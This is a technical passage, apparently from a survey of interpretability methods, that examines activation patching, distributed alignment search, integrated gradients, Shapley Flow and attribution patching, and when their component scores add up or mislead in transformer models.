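Vig and colleagues infer that neurons combine synergistically, because patching them together has a larger effect than the sum of their individual effects. Patching every neuron at the profession word, including its embedding, amounts to replacing the word, so the joint effect must equal the effect of that replacement. The metric could explain most of why the individual effects add up to so little.

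Vig and colleagues measured the proportional change in a ratio of probabilities, in this case "he" to "she". Adding to the logit difference multiplies this ratio. An effect of 112.3 means the ratio grows 113-fold, which requires the logit difference to increase by 4.7. If 1,000 neurons each independently contributed an equal share of that increase, each would raise the ratio by about 0.47 percent. Their individual effects would add up to 4.7, close to the sum of 4.0 that Vig and colleagues found.

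The same metric is almost additive in the head experiment, where the effects were much smaller. The total effect on that dataset in GPT-2 small was 0.25, and many small independent contributions that jointly produced this effect would add up to 0.22. Equally independent parts would therefore look independent in the head experiment and strongly synergistic in the neuron experiment. This calculation is rough, because the published figures are averages over many prompts and the neurons of successive layers carry some of the same signal. It doesn't rule out synergy among the neurons, but the shortfall alone is weak evidence for it.

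The heads' effects were nearly additive, but this result has a narrow scope because the patches changed only attention weights and the prompts differed by one pronoun. The sum of their individual effects can also be close to the joint effect when positive and negative interactions cancel. Vig and colleagues found that ten heads were enough to match the effect of all 144 in GPT-2 small, and that many of the other heads reduced the effect.

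In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) avoided both problems that affect the neuron comparison. They told Llama-2 chat models to complete factual statements without using a certain word, which was sometimes the right answer. They then split the final residual stream of the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 terms: the embedding, 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs. They patched terms only in that final sum, so no component could respond to a change in another and no signal was counted twice. They measured effects in log-odds, which add as logits do when only the answer's logit changes.

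Patching the 35 highest-ranked components together suppressed the right answer as strongly as patching all 1,057. For small groups, the sum of the individual effects was close to the joint effect, especially in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. For larger groups, the joint effect exceeded the sum in all three models. Because the measurement excludes every later component, the excess can come only from the last steps, where the model rescales the whole residual stream and converts the scores of all tokens into probabilities.

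## When one direction shows a larger effect than the component that contains it

Patching a single direction of an activation sometimes moves the output much further than patching the whole activation. Writing out what such a patch changes helps show how this can happen.

### Patching along a direction

Let $h_{\text{clean}}$ and $h_{\text{corr}}$ be the activations of the same component in the clean and corrupted runs, and let $v$ be a vector of length 1. A patch along $v$ replaces only the activation's coordinate in that direction:

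$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{corr}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{clean}} - v \cdot h_{\text{corr}})\, v$$

If $v$ lies along one neuron, this is ordinary neuron patching. Otherwise the patch changes many neurons at once in fixed proportions.

There are infinitely many possible directions, so researchers have to search for useful ones. The best-known method is distributed alignment search (DAS). It starts from a random direction, patches along it for many pairs of prompts, and uses gradient descent to adjust the direction, but not the model's weights, until the patch produces the desired output. DAS therefore selects a direction for its effect on the output.

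### A direction inside an MLP that barely matters

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used DAS on the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small to look for the signal that determines whether the name movers avoid the first or the second name. Their paired prompts differ only in the order of the names at the start ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary"), so the right answer is the same in both. Patching the position signal from one prompt into the other should make the model choose the wrong name.

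Because the answers are the same, the clean-corrupted gap is too small to divide by. Makelov and colleagues instead report the fraction of the original logit difference that the patch removes. At 100 percent the two names have equal logits, and above 100 percent the wrong name has the higher logit. All patches in the table are at the last token in layer 8, between the S-Inhibition heads and the name movers.

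| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP, found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The part that has no effect on the MLP's output | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after the layer | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream, found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |

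Patching the whole MLP slightly increases the model's confidence in the right name, but patching one direction in its 3,072-dimensional activation space removes nearly half of the logit difference. The direction also works on names, objects and sentence templates that were not in the DAS training data, so it isn't simply overfitted to particular prompts.

The third and fourth rows point to the cause. The MLP's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activity don't affect the output and form the nullspace of the output weights. The direction DAS found has one part in the nullspace and one part outside it, and neither has much effect alone.

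### How two ineffective directions combine

Makelov and colleagues explain the result with a network that has one input, three hidden units and one output:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The network's output always equals its input. Unit $h_1$ varies with the input but does not affect the output. Unit $h_2$ would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so it is called dormant. Unit $h_3$ carries the signal from input to output.

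Suppose the clean input is 5 and the corrupted input is 1, so the gap is 4. Patching along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ takes three steps:

1. The clean activation (5, 0, 5) has a coordinate of $5/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, and the corrupted activation (1, 0, 1) has a coordinate of $1/\sqrt{2}$. The difference comes entirely from $h_1$.
2. Multiplying this difference by $v$ gives (2, 2, 0), so half of the change in $h_1$ also appears in $h_2$.
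3. Adding it to the corrupted activation gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

The patch fully restores the clean output without changing the unit that normally carries the signal. The table compares this patch with others in the same network.

| Patch | Hidden units | Output | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$, both replaced | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
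| Direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| Direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, −2, 1) | −3 | −1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 1 |

If $h_1$ and $h_2$ make up the MLP and $h_3$ is its bypass, this is an extreme form of the GPT-2 result. Replacing the whole MLP has an effect of 0, while replacing one direction in it has an effect of 1. The opposite combination has an effect of −1, and replacing the whole MLP applies both changes, which cancel.

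### How far a part can exceed the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* generalizes this calculation. Let $\Delta$ be the change in an activation between the two runs, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output metric with respect to that activation. As long as the rest of the model is roughly linear, the effects before division by the gap are

$$e(v) = (v \cdot w)(v \cdot \Delta), \qquad e(\text{whole}) = w \cdot \Delta$$

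If the activation is split into directions at right angles to each other, their effects add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. The largest possible effect belongs to the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$:

$$e_{\max} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w \rVert \lVert \Delta \rVert\big)$$

For the two-unit component above, $\Delta = (4, 0)$ and $w = (0, 2)$. Patching the whole component has an effect of 0, while patching the best direction has an effect of 4, which is the entire gap. More generally, if the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$ is $\theta$, the best direction's effect is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\cos\theta)$ times the whole component's. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle in the final residual stream at the last token was 79.7 degrees, which gives a factor of about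 3.3.

A trained direction can have a larger effect than the whole component that contains it. Patching the entire final stream at the last token must score exactly 1, but the directions that DAS found there with its usual training objective had median scores between 1.64 and 3.00 in the fourteen models tested. Changing only the objective, so that it penalized any departure from the effect of switching the whole input, produced directions that were typically within 3 percent of that effect. Most of the excess therefore comes from rewarding larger effects during training.

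This also happens at earlier layers. In six small models, DAS directions had significantly larger effects than the whole residual state at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. At the verb of a film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, the whole state after layer 10 scored 0.09 and one direction scored 0.86. Much of the excess in these models came from changes in how strongly later heads attended to the patched position.

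Patching a smaller unit can have a larger effect, but that doesn't necessarily make it a better localization. The 0.86 effect shows that a change along that direction can control the answer, but the model may normally send a smaller share of the signal through the verb at that layer.

This distinction may also explain why ROME can edit a fact in layers where causal tracing doesn't locate it. Makelov and colleagues found that, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits closely resemble an intervention along one direction of the MLP's neurons. When they removed the part of the direction in the nullspace, the intervention had almost no effect. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant route, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

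### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the developers of DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think such directions reflect how networks represent information across many neurons.

Their main argument is that the test for an illusion also rejects good directions. In the toy network, they take $h_3$, the direction that everyone accepts, and remove its nullspace part, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20 percent of the effect remains.

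That figure depends on using a vector of length 0.45 in a formula that requires length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but patching with the rescaled vector restores the full output of 5. Their objection still holds in a different form, because the suspect direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves a vector that points the same way and so also passes the test after rescaling. The test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network, because the output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer. It is more informative for a real MLP, whose output has hundreds of dimensions.

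Whether a direction looks suspect depends partly on what counts as a natural part of the model. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of the toy network's hidden layer makes the suspect direction look like the one that carries the signal. One could also say that the real MLP contains two position signals that cancel. They consider this unlikely because the cancellation would have to be almost exact, and because the MLP's learned weights don't seem to matter. When they replaced those weights with random ones and trained a new direction, its effect was even larger. This is strong evidence that the effect depends on the MLP's place between the two groups of heads rather than on anything it learned.

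Wu and colleagues also dispute that the patch succeeded, because it changed the prediction to the wrong name in only 4.2 percent of cases. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove half of the logit difference without changing the prediction. But the average difference here was about 3.3 logits, so the patch removed roughly 1.5, which is a substantial shift for one component. Still, the prediction rarely changed, so the direction can't control the answer by itself.

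Their criticism of the factual-recall experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model produce one particular answer, so it is weak evidence about how the model recalls facts in general.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the John-and-Mary experiment, their best residual-stream direction produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the MLP. They conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. Both groups therefore agree on where that information is, and disagree mainly about what to call the MLP's effect.

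### Why directions in the residual stream are more trustworthy

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because a signal can bypass an MLP but not the stream at its own position.

They also checked their residual-stream direction in ways that don't depend on the size of its effect:

- Removing the part that the name movers' queries ignore reduced the score only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent.
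- The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the names. They had computed the latter from the attention scores, without training on the model's answers.
- Only the S-Inhibition heads wrote different amounts along it depending on the order of the names, which matches their known role.

These checks are better evidence than the 140.7 percent figure, which exceeds the score for the whole stream. The results from *Whose Effect Is It?* also come from the residual stream, so choosing that location doesn't prevent inflated effects. As a further precaution, *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) patches the residual stream along groups of directions chosen without using the patching effect, so that they depend on each other as little as possible.

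### Activations outside their normal range

Patching one direction can create an activation that the component never has. In the toy network, the patch sets $h_2$ to 2, a value that no input produces. Patching the whole component avoids this problem because its new activation comes from a real run, although the combination with the rest of the model may still be unusual.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching one direction can easily push a component's activations outside their normal distribution. Suppose the normal activations fill a circle of radius 1. Patching the vertical coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They also found that patched activations differed from normal ones in experiments with DAS and two other common methods.

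The difference is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later layers. The paper calls it "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the model that is inactive on normal inputs. In one example, a small network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive. The third unit is inactive for every normal input. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class-B activation turns on only the third unit, so the network outputs "A" through a pathway it never uses for real members of class A.

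Grant and colleagues partly address this by adding a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to normal ones with the same intended content. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the difference without lowering accuracy. They caution that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the difference is smaller. Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that keeping patches close to the original activation also limits interaction.

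Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect hidden pathways. In four models, they planted pathways that stayed inactive on all the test prompts, then switched the pathways off to see which patches had relied on them. When they trained DAS on these models for a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100 percent of its successful patches worked mainly through planted pathways that drove individual units outside their normal range.

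The patched activation's distance from normal ones did not reliably reveal the problem. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest normal activation performed worse than chance, because successes that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal activations. Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much normal activations vary in each direction, gave inconsistent results. The library *reward-lens* (2026) uses it to flag patches, with a default threshold of 2. For Gaussian activations with 768 dimensions, the unscaled distance is typically about 28, so that threshold would flag nearly everything unless the library rescales the distance.

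A better test was to force later neurons back into their normal ranges and see whether the effect disappeared. It worked well when individual neurons were outside those ranges, but was much less reliable when only their combination was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, this test flagged at most 0.8 percent of successful patches. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30 percent of successful patches on a subject-verb agreement task when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the main directions of normal variation. Hidden pathways may therefore be rare in ordinary use, but the low figures don't rule out pathways that depend on unusual combinations of individually normal neurons.

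## Attribution scores that add up to the whole effect

The effects of individual patches can add up to much more or much less than the clean-corrupted gap. Some methods instead divide the gap among the parts of a model, so that the scores always sum to it, a property known as completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that completeness is appealing because the scores together account for the whole change in the output, which gives the size and sign of each score a definite meaning.

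### Integrated gradients

The best-known complete method is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced for input features such as the pixels of an image. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one and accumulates the gradient of the output along the way. With the corrupted input $x'$ as the baseline and the clean input $x$ as the end point, the score of feature $i$ is

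$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The proof of completeness is short. By the chain rule, the metric changes along the line at the rate

$$\frac{dM}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the gap, $M(x) - M(x')$, on the left and the sum of the scores on the right.

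A single gradient doesn't have this property. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If the input moves from 0 to 2, the gradient at the end point is 0, so a score based on it would be 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope of 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, then multiplies that average by the distance of 2 to get 1.

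Completeness requires some way of dividing interactions. In the earlier case of a component and its bypass, with an output of $0.3m + 0.2b + 0.5mb$, the denoising effects summed to 0.5 and the noising effects to 1.5. Integrated gradients gives $m$ a score of 0.55, the average of its slope, which rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.8 along the line. It gives $b$ a score of 0.45, so the two scores sum to 1. Each score includes half of the 0.5 interaction.

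Other complete methods can divide an interaction differently, and so can rank the same two units differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which go from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients credits the whole change to the first input. The Shapley-Shubik method, from economics, switches the inputs one at a time, averages over the possible orders, and gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result to the other.

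### From inputs to hidden units

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to units inside a network. The conductance of a hidden unit $z_j$ is the part of the integrated gradients that flows through it. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) showed that this is equivalent to integrating gradients along the path that the hidden activations themselves follow:

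$$\text{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial z_j}\, \frac{dz_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

If the output depends on the input only through the units of one layer, the chain rule gives $dM/d\alpha = \sum_j (\partial M / \partial z_j)(dz_j / d\alpha)$, so that layer's conductances sum to the gap.

The attention heads of one transformer layer don't satisfy this condition, because the residual stream bypasses them. Their conductances add up to the gap only when the conductance of the stream entering the layer is included. In the toy model, MLP B has a conductance of 0.6, and the signal that bypasses it accounts for the other 0.4.

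Predicting the effect of changing one unit is also a different aim from dividing up a total, so a complete score needn't be the best predictor. Dhamdhere and colleagues took 100 images and, for each, removed the ten filters with the highest conductance from an image classifier, one at a time. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the resulting drop in the classifier's score, while the gradient multiplied by the activation, which is not complete, had a correlation of 0.92. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that removing one filter at a time is much like measuring a gradient, which favours the simpler score.

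### Connections and cuts

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) scores connections instead of units. The paper develops the method for causal graphs of input variables, but the arithmetic applies to any network without loops.

When a connection is switched off, the receiver keeps using the sender's old value. Switching off one connection at a time can hide important connections. In the earlier OR arrangement, for example, both connections would score 0. Shapley Flow instead starts from the baseline and switches routes on one after another. It credits each change in the output to every connection on the route that caused it, then averages the credit over many orders. Each of the two connections in the OR arrangement then gets half the credit.

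The resulting scores sum to the gap on every cut, and a connection has the same score in every cut that includes it. The scores of the connections into a unit therefore add up to the same total as the scores of the connections out of it.

The toy model has three cuts:

| Cut | Scores of its connections | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Between the source token and $u$ | Source to $u$: 1 | 1 |
| Just after $u$ | $u$ to output: 0.4; $u$ to MLP B: 0.6 | 1 |
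| Just before the output | $u$ to output: 0.4; MLP B to output: 0.6 | 1 |

The scores across one cut can sum to the gap. Scores from different cuts describe the same gap, so adding them together counts the same signal more than once. For example, the scores on all four connections add up to 2.6, but this total isn't meaningful because the 0.6 that enters B is the same signal as the 0.6 that leaves it.

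Pooling the scores also makes a ranking misleading, even if nobody adds them. A combined list would put the connection from the source (1) above the connection from B to the output (0.6), but the first score already includes the second. Comparing the two connections out of $u$ is fair, and it shows that 60 percent of the signal goes through B and 40 percent goes around it.

Wang and colleagues use the idea of a cut to explain why existing methods disagree. In one of their examples, the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler runs, and both affect whether the pavement is wet and therefore slippery. A method that divides the credit right next to the model's output gives the season no credit, because its influence is indirect, while one that divides it at the start of the graph gives the season all of it.

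The same pattern appears in a model that predicts survival from health data. For one person, the first kind of method gave serum protein a score of −0.09 and the broader category of blood protein a score of 0. The second kind gave serum protein 0 and blood protein −0.08. Pooling the two sets of scores would make protein look about twice as important as it does in either set.

The next table applies the rule to common sets of transformer units.

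| Set of units or connections | On one cut? |
|---|---|
| The residual stream after one layer, divided by token position | Yes |
| All heads of one layer, plus the stream that enters the layer | Yes |
| The direct connections from the embedding, heads and MLPs to the final stream at the last position | Yes |
| All heads of one layer, without the stream | Only part of one |
| Heads from several layers, scored by total effect | No |
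| A head in layer 9 and the stream after layer 10 | No |

Direct logit attribution uses the cut in the third row. Choosing units from a single cut prevents double counting, but it doesn't make their ordinary patching effects add up, because the units can still interact.

### Attribution patching

Integrated gradients and Shapley Flow both require many runs of the model. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced as a fast estimate of activation patching, uses a single gradient from the corrupted run:

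$$\hat{E}(u) = \frac{(a_u^{\text{clean}} - a_u^{\text{corr}}) \cdot \nabla_{a_u} M}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $a_u$ is the activation of unit $u$. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every unit in the model. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. The saving can be far larger for neurons. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt.

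Head scores within a layer sum to the layer's score because the heads' outputs add up to the layer's output, so they all share the same gradient $g_\ell$:

$$\sum_h \big(a_{\ell,h}^{\text{clean}} - a_{\ell,h}^{\text{corr}}\big) \cdot g_\ell = \Big(\sum_h a_{\ell,h}^{\text{clean}} - \sum_h a_{\ell,h}^{\text{corr}}\Big) \cdot g_\ell$$

This fails across layers because the gradient at layer 7 already includes the effect of layer 7's output through layer 8. In the toy model, which is linear, the scores of A and B therefore sum to 1.6, as their exact effects do.

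Scoring connections solves this problem. Nanda describes a version that multiplies the change in a sender's output by the part of the gradient that passes through one receiver. The scores of all the connections into a receiver, including the one from the embedding, then sum to the receiver's score.

Even on a complete cut, attribution patching may not account for the whole gap, because it uses only the slope at one end of the line. For the output $0.3m + 0.2b + 0.5mb$, it gives scores of 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to half of the gap.

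Integrating the gradient can supply the missing half, depending on which activations move. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, distinguish two procedures that are both called integrated gradients. One moves a single head's activation along the line and holds the rest of the model's inputs to the calculation fixed, which gives exactly that head's patching effect. The other moves all the activations together, so each score includes part of the interactions. In the example, $m$ scores 0.3 by the first procedure and 0.55 by the second.

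### Completing the sum with a remainder

Another way to make scores add up is to include a term for everything they leave out. Researchers do this when they break activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates an activation $a$ as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_k$, called features. The approximation is never perfect, so they keep the difference as an error term $\varepsilon$:

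$$a = \sum_k f_k d_k + b + \varepsilon$$

The constant $b$ is the same in both runs. With $g$ for the gradient and $\Delta$ for the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, the attribution score before division by the gap splits exactly:

$$g \cdot \Delta a = \sum_k \Delta f_k\, (g \cdot d_k) + g \cdot \Delta \varepsilon$$

Marks and colleagues include such error nodes in their sparse feature circuits, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) include them in the attribution graphs of *Circuit Tracing*.

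A feature is a single direction, while an error node is a whole vector containing everything the features missed. Suppose the activation at one position has a score of 0.9, of which 30 features contribute 0.6, with none above 0.08, and the error node contributes 0.3. The error node would rank first by a wide margin. This would mean that the features leave a third of the effect at that position unexplained, not that the error node is the most important single cause.

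A small error score can also be misleading, because the error vector can contain large positive and negative contributions that cancel. Any list of scores adds up to the whole effect once it includes a remainder, so a correct total is no evidence that the named features are the right ones.

### Why the estimate is worse for some units

Nanda compared attribution patching with exact patching on the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small. Attribution patching gave good estimates for heads and most layer outputs, but bad ones for the residual stream and the first MLP.

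One reason is the size of the change. A linear estimate ignores curvature, which matters more as a patch gets larger. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, the error is

$$\text{exact effect} - \text{estimate} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{higher-order terms}$$

Doubling $\delta$ doubles the estimate but quadruples the leading term of the error.

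Suppose a whole unit has an exact effect of 1, of which 0.6 is linear and 0.4 comes from curvature. A linear estimate misses 40 percent of it. If the change is divided into ten equal parts that point the same way, each part has a linear effect of 0.06 and a curvature term of only 0.004, so the estimate misses about 6 percent of each part's exact effect. But the ten exact effects add up to only 0.64, and the remaining 0.36 comes from interactions among the parts. The estimate for a group can therefore be inaccurate even when the estimates for its parts are accurate.

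Layer normalization, which rescales the stream, adds a further problem for large patches. Changing the stream's length has no effect after rescaling, so the gradient is zero along the stream's current direction. Suppose a stream has two dimensions, and the metric is the second coordinate minus the first after rescaling to length 1. If the corrupted stream is (1, 0) and the clean stream is (0, 1), the metric goes from −1 to 1. Patching the whole stream produces all of this change, so its effect as a fraction of the total is 1. Attribution patching gives only 0.5, because the gradient at the corrupted stream is zero for the first coordinate.

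This has little effect on small patches. Adding 0.1 to the second coordinate of the corrupted stream changes the metric by 0.104, and the estimate is 0.100. Nanda expected estimates for the late residual stream to be nearly perfect, because so little of the model comes after it, but found that normalization broke them. He suggests treating the normalization scale as a constant, which in this example gives the correct effect of 1 for the whole stream. But he warns that this would be wrong if a model uses normalization as part of its computation.

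The first MLP, the extended embedding, has a different problem. There is no reason to expect a straight line between the embeddings of two words to pass through meaningful values.

Attribution patching is not always reliable for attention heads. Kramár and colleagues found two ways it can miss important units. The first is saturation, when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1 and its slope is nearly zero. If an attention score rises from −6 to 0 and the weight follows a sigmoid curve, the weight goes from 0.002 to 0.5, but extrapolating from the initial slope gives an increase of only 0.015. They solve this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

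The second is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a unit has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 5 percent too large, the estimated total falls to 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. To address this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the estimates.

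That makes a large effect harder to miss, but the scores no longer add up to the whole effect. Two heads with scores of 0.5 and −0.5 contribute nothing as a pair, but their absolute values add up to 1. This is acceptable for Kramár and colleagues, who use the scores to find candidates and then test them by exact patching. They report results for attention units and neurons separately because they expect effect sizes to differ with granularity. They don't test whole layers or residual streams.

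### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang measured the errors on factual prompts for several kinds of unit. They also tested correcting the estimate by adding the curvature term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, which requires one more backward pass.

| Unit | Models tested | Median error of the estimate | Median error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 4 | 4.1–7.4% | 0.5–1.3% |
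| Neuron, after its activation function | 2 | 4.3–6.2% | 4.0–6.1% |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 3 | 32.8–35.4% | 11.7–15.6% |
| Residual stream | 2 | 42.1–45.4% | 13.6–14.2% |
| MLP output | 1 | 45.6% | 15.7% |

The two rows for neurons show that size is not the only factor. As Kramár and colleagues note, exact patching gives the same result before and after a neuron's activation function. But the attribution patching estimate is far less accurate before it, because the gradient must then also approximate the function. A ranking based on attribution patching can therefore depend on whether the software records neurons before or after the activation function.

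The figure for heads is low partly because most heads have little effect on any given task. Zhang and Wang also calculated the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects. On factual recall, it was between 42 and 69 percent of the range of exact effects in the five models they tested. Correcting the estimate in five small steps reduced the error only to between 32 and 64 percent. Gradient estimates can therefore be accurate for most heads but poor for the ones researchers most want to find.

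To identify untrustworthy estimates, Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\lvert \delta^{\top} H \delta \rvert}{2\, \lvert \text{estimate} \rvert}$$

A value near 0 suggests the estimate is sound, while a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. The curvature must be that of the whole network after the patch. Using only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function made the estimates worse than no correction.

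Their clearest example is head 4.11 of GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task.

| Method | Effect of head 4.11 | Rank among 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.765 | 7 |
| Attribution patching | 0.174 | 27 |
| Attribution patching with correction | 0.404 | 12 |

The head's reliability score is 1.32, well above the 0.3 that Zhang and Wang use as a warning level, but it still understates the error. The curvature term, which is the leading error term, adds 0.230 to the estimate, while higher-order terms account for the remaining 0.361 of the error. In Pythia-410M, the warning level flagged 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the estimates it flagged were off by that much.

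The correction can also overshoot. On the John-and-Mary task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error for the top five heads from 22 to 47 percent, and taking five small steps brought it down to 18 percent. Estimating individual effects more accurately also doesn't make them add up. Because the corrected scores are closer to exact patching, they lose the linear estimate's additivity within a layer.

### Conservation rules

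*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the speed of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among each layer's inputs so that the total stays the same. To preserve the total, the method treats parts of the calculation as constants, including the scale in layer normalization and the attention weights. Where a model multiplies two signals, each gets half of the credit. For a product of 3 and 2, multiplying each signal by its gradient would give 6 and 6, which add up to twice the actual output, while the halving rule gives 3 and 3.

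Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 John-and-Mary prompt pairs in eight models. The new coefficients helped most for the residual stream and MLP outputs, where gradient estimates are least accurate. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. A few badly estimated units, such as the first MLP, can greatly lower such a correlation, so some of the MLP estimates may have been useful even when the correlation was 0.006.

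Scores that conserve the total within one run may not add up to the gap between two runs. If one of the two signals in the product goes from 3 to 6 and the other stays at 2, the output rises from 6 to 12, but the halving rule attributes only 3 of those 6 units to the change. The scores across a cut sum to the gap only if the constants from the original run also describe the other run well.

The attention rule has a similar drawback. Treating attention weights as constants removes any effect that works by changing where a later head attends. S-Inhibition heads work this way, so applying the rule strictly should underestimate their effect. Sundararajan and colleagues object more generally that relevance propagation can give different scores to two networks whose outputs match on every input, because its rules depend on how each network carries out the calculation.

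The high correlations also don't show that scores are comparable across kinds of unit. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues computed the correlations separately for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. A correlation stays the same if every score of one kind is half its proper size, so a method's scores could correlate almost perfectly with exact patching within each kind and still rank an MLP wrongly against an attention layer.

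## Totals, averages and sets of equal size

When researchers patch every head and every MLP in a model, their conclusion about which kind of component matters more depends on how they pool the scores, because a transformer has many more heads than MLPs.

### Four answers from one experiment

In their tool-choice study, Wu and colleagues replaced the output of each head and each MLP with its output from a request for a different tool. They measured how much this changed the score of the original tool's first token, averaged over ten pairs of tools. Gemma 3 4B has 272 heads and 34 MLPs, and Qwen 3 4B has 1,152 heads and 36 MLPs.

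| | Gemma heads | Gemma MLPs | Ratio | Qwen heads | Qwen MLPs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 73.3 | 17.8 | 4.1 | 25.8 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.094 | 0.2 |
| Strongest component | 6.48 | 2.13 | 3.0 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| Sum of the strongest three | 12.6 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.9 |
| Sum of the strongest five | 16.1 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.0 |

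In Gemma, heads have about four times the total effect of MLPs, but the average MLP has 1.94 times the effect of the average head. In Qwen, the heads' total is more than seven times as large, while the average MLP has 4.19 times the effect of the average head. The two comparisons differ only by the number of components:

$$\frac{\text{total for heads}}{\text{total for MLPs}} = \frac{\text{number of heads}}{\text{number of MLPs}} \times \frac{\text{average head}}{\text{average MLP}}$$

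Gemma has 8 heads for every MLP, and 8 divided by 1.94 is 4.1. Qwen has 32, and 32 divided by 4.19 is 7.6.

Wu and colleagues compare the strongest components instead of the totals, because a model with more heads would have a higher total. They conclude that attention contributes more than the MLPs in Gemma and that the two are comparable in Qwen.

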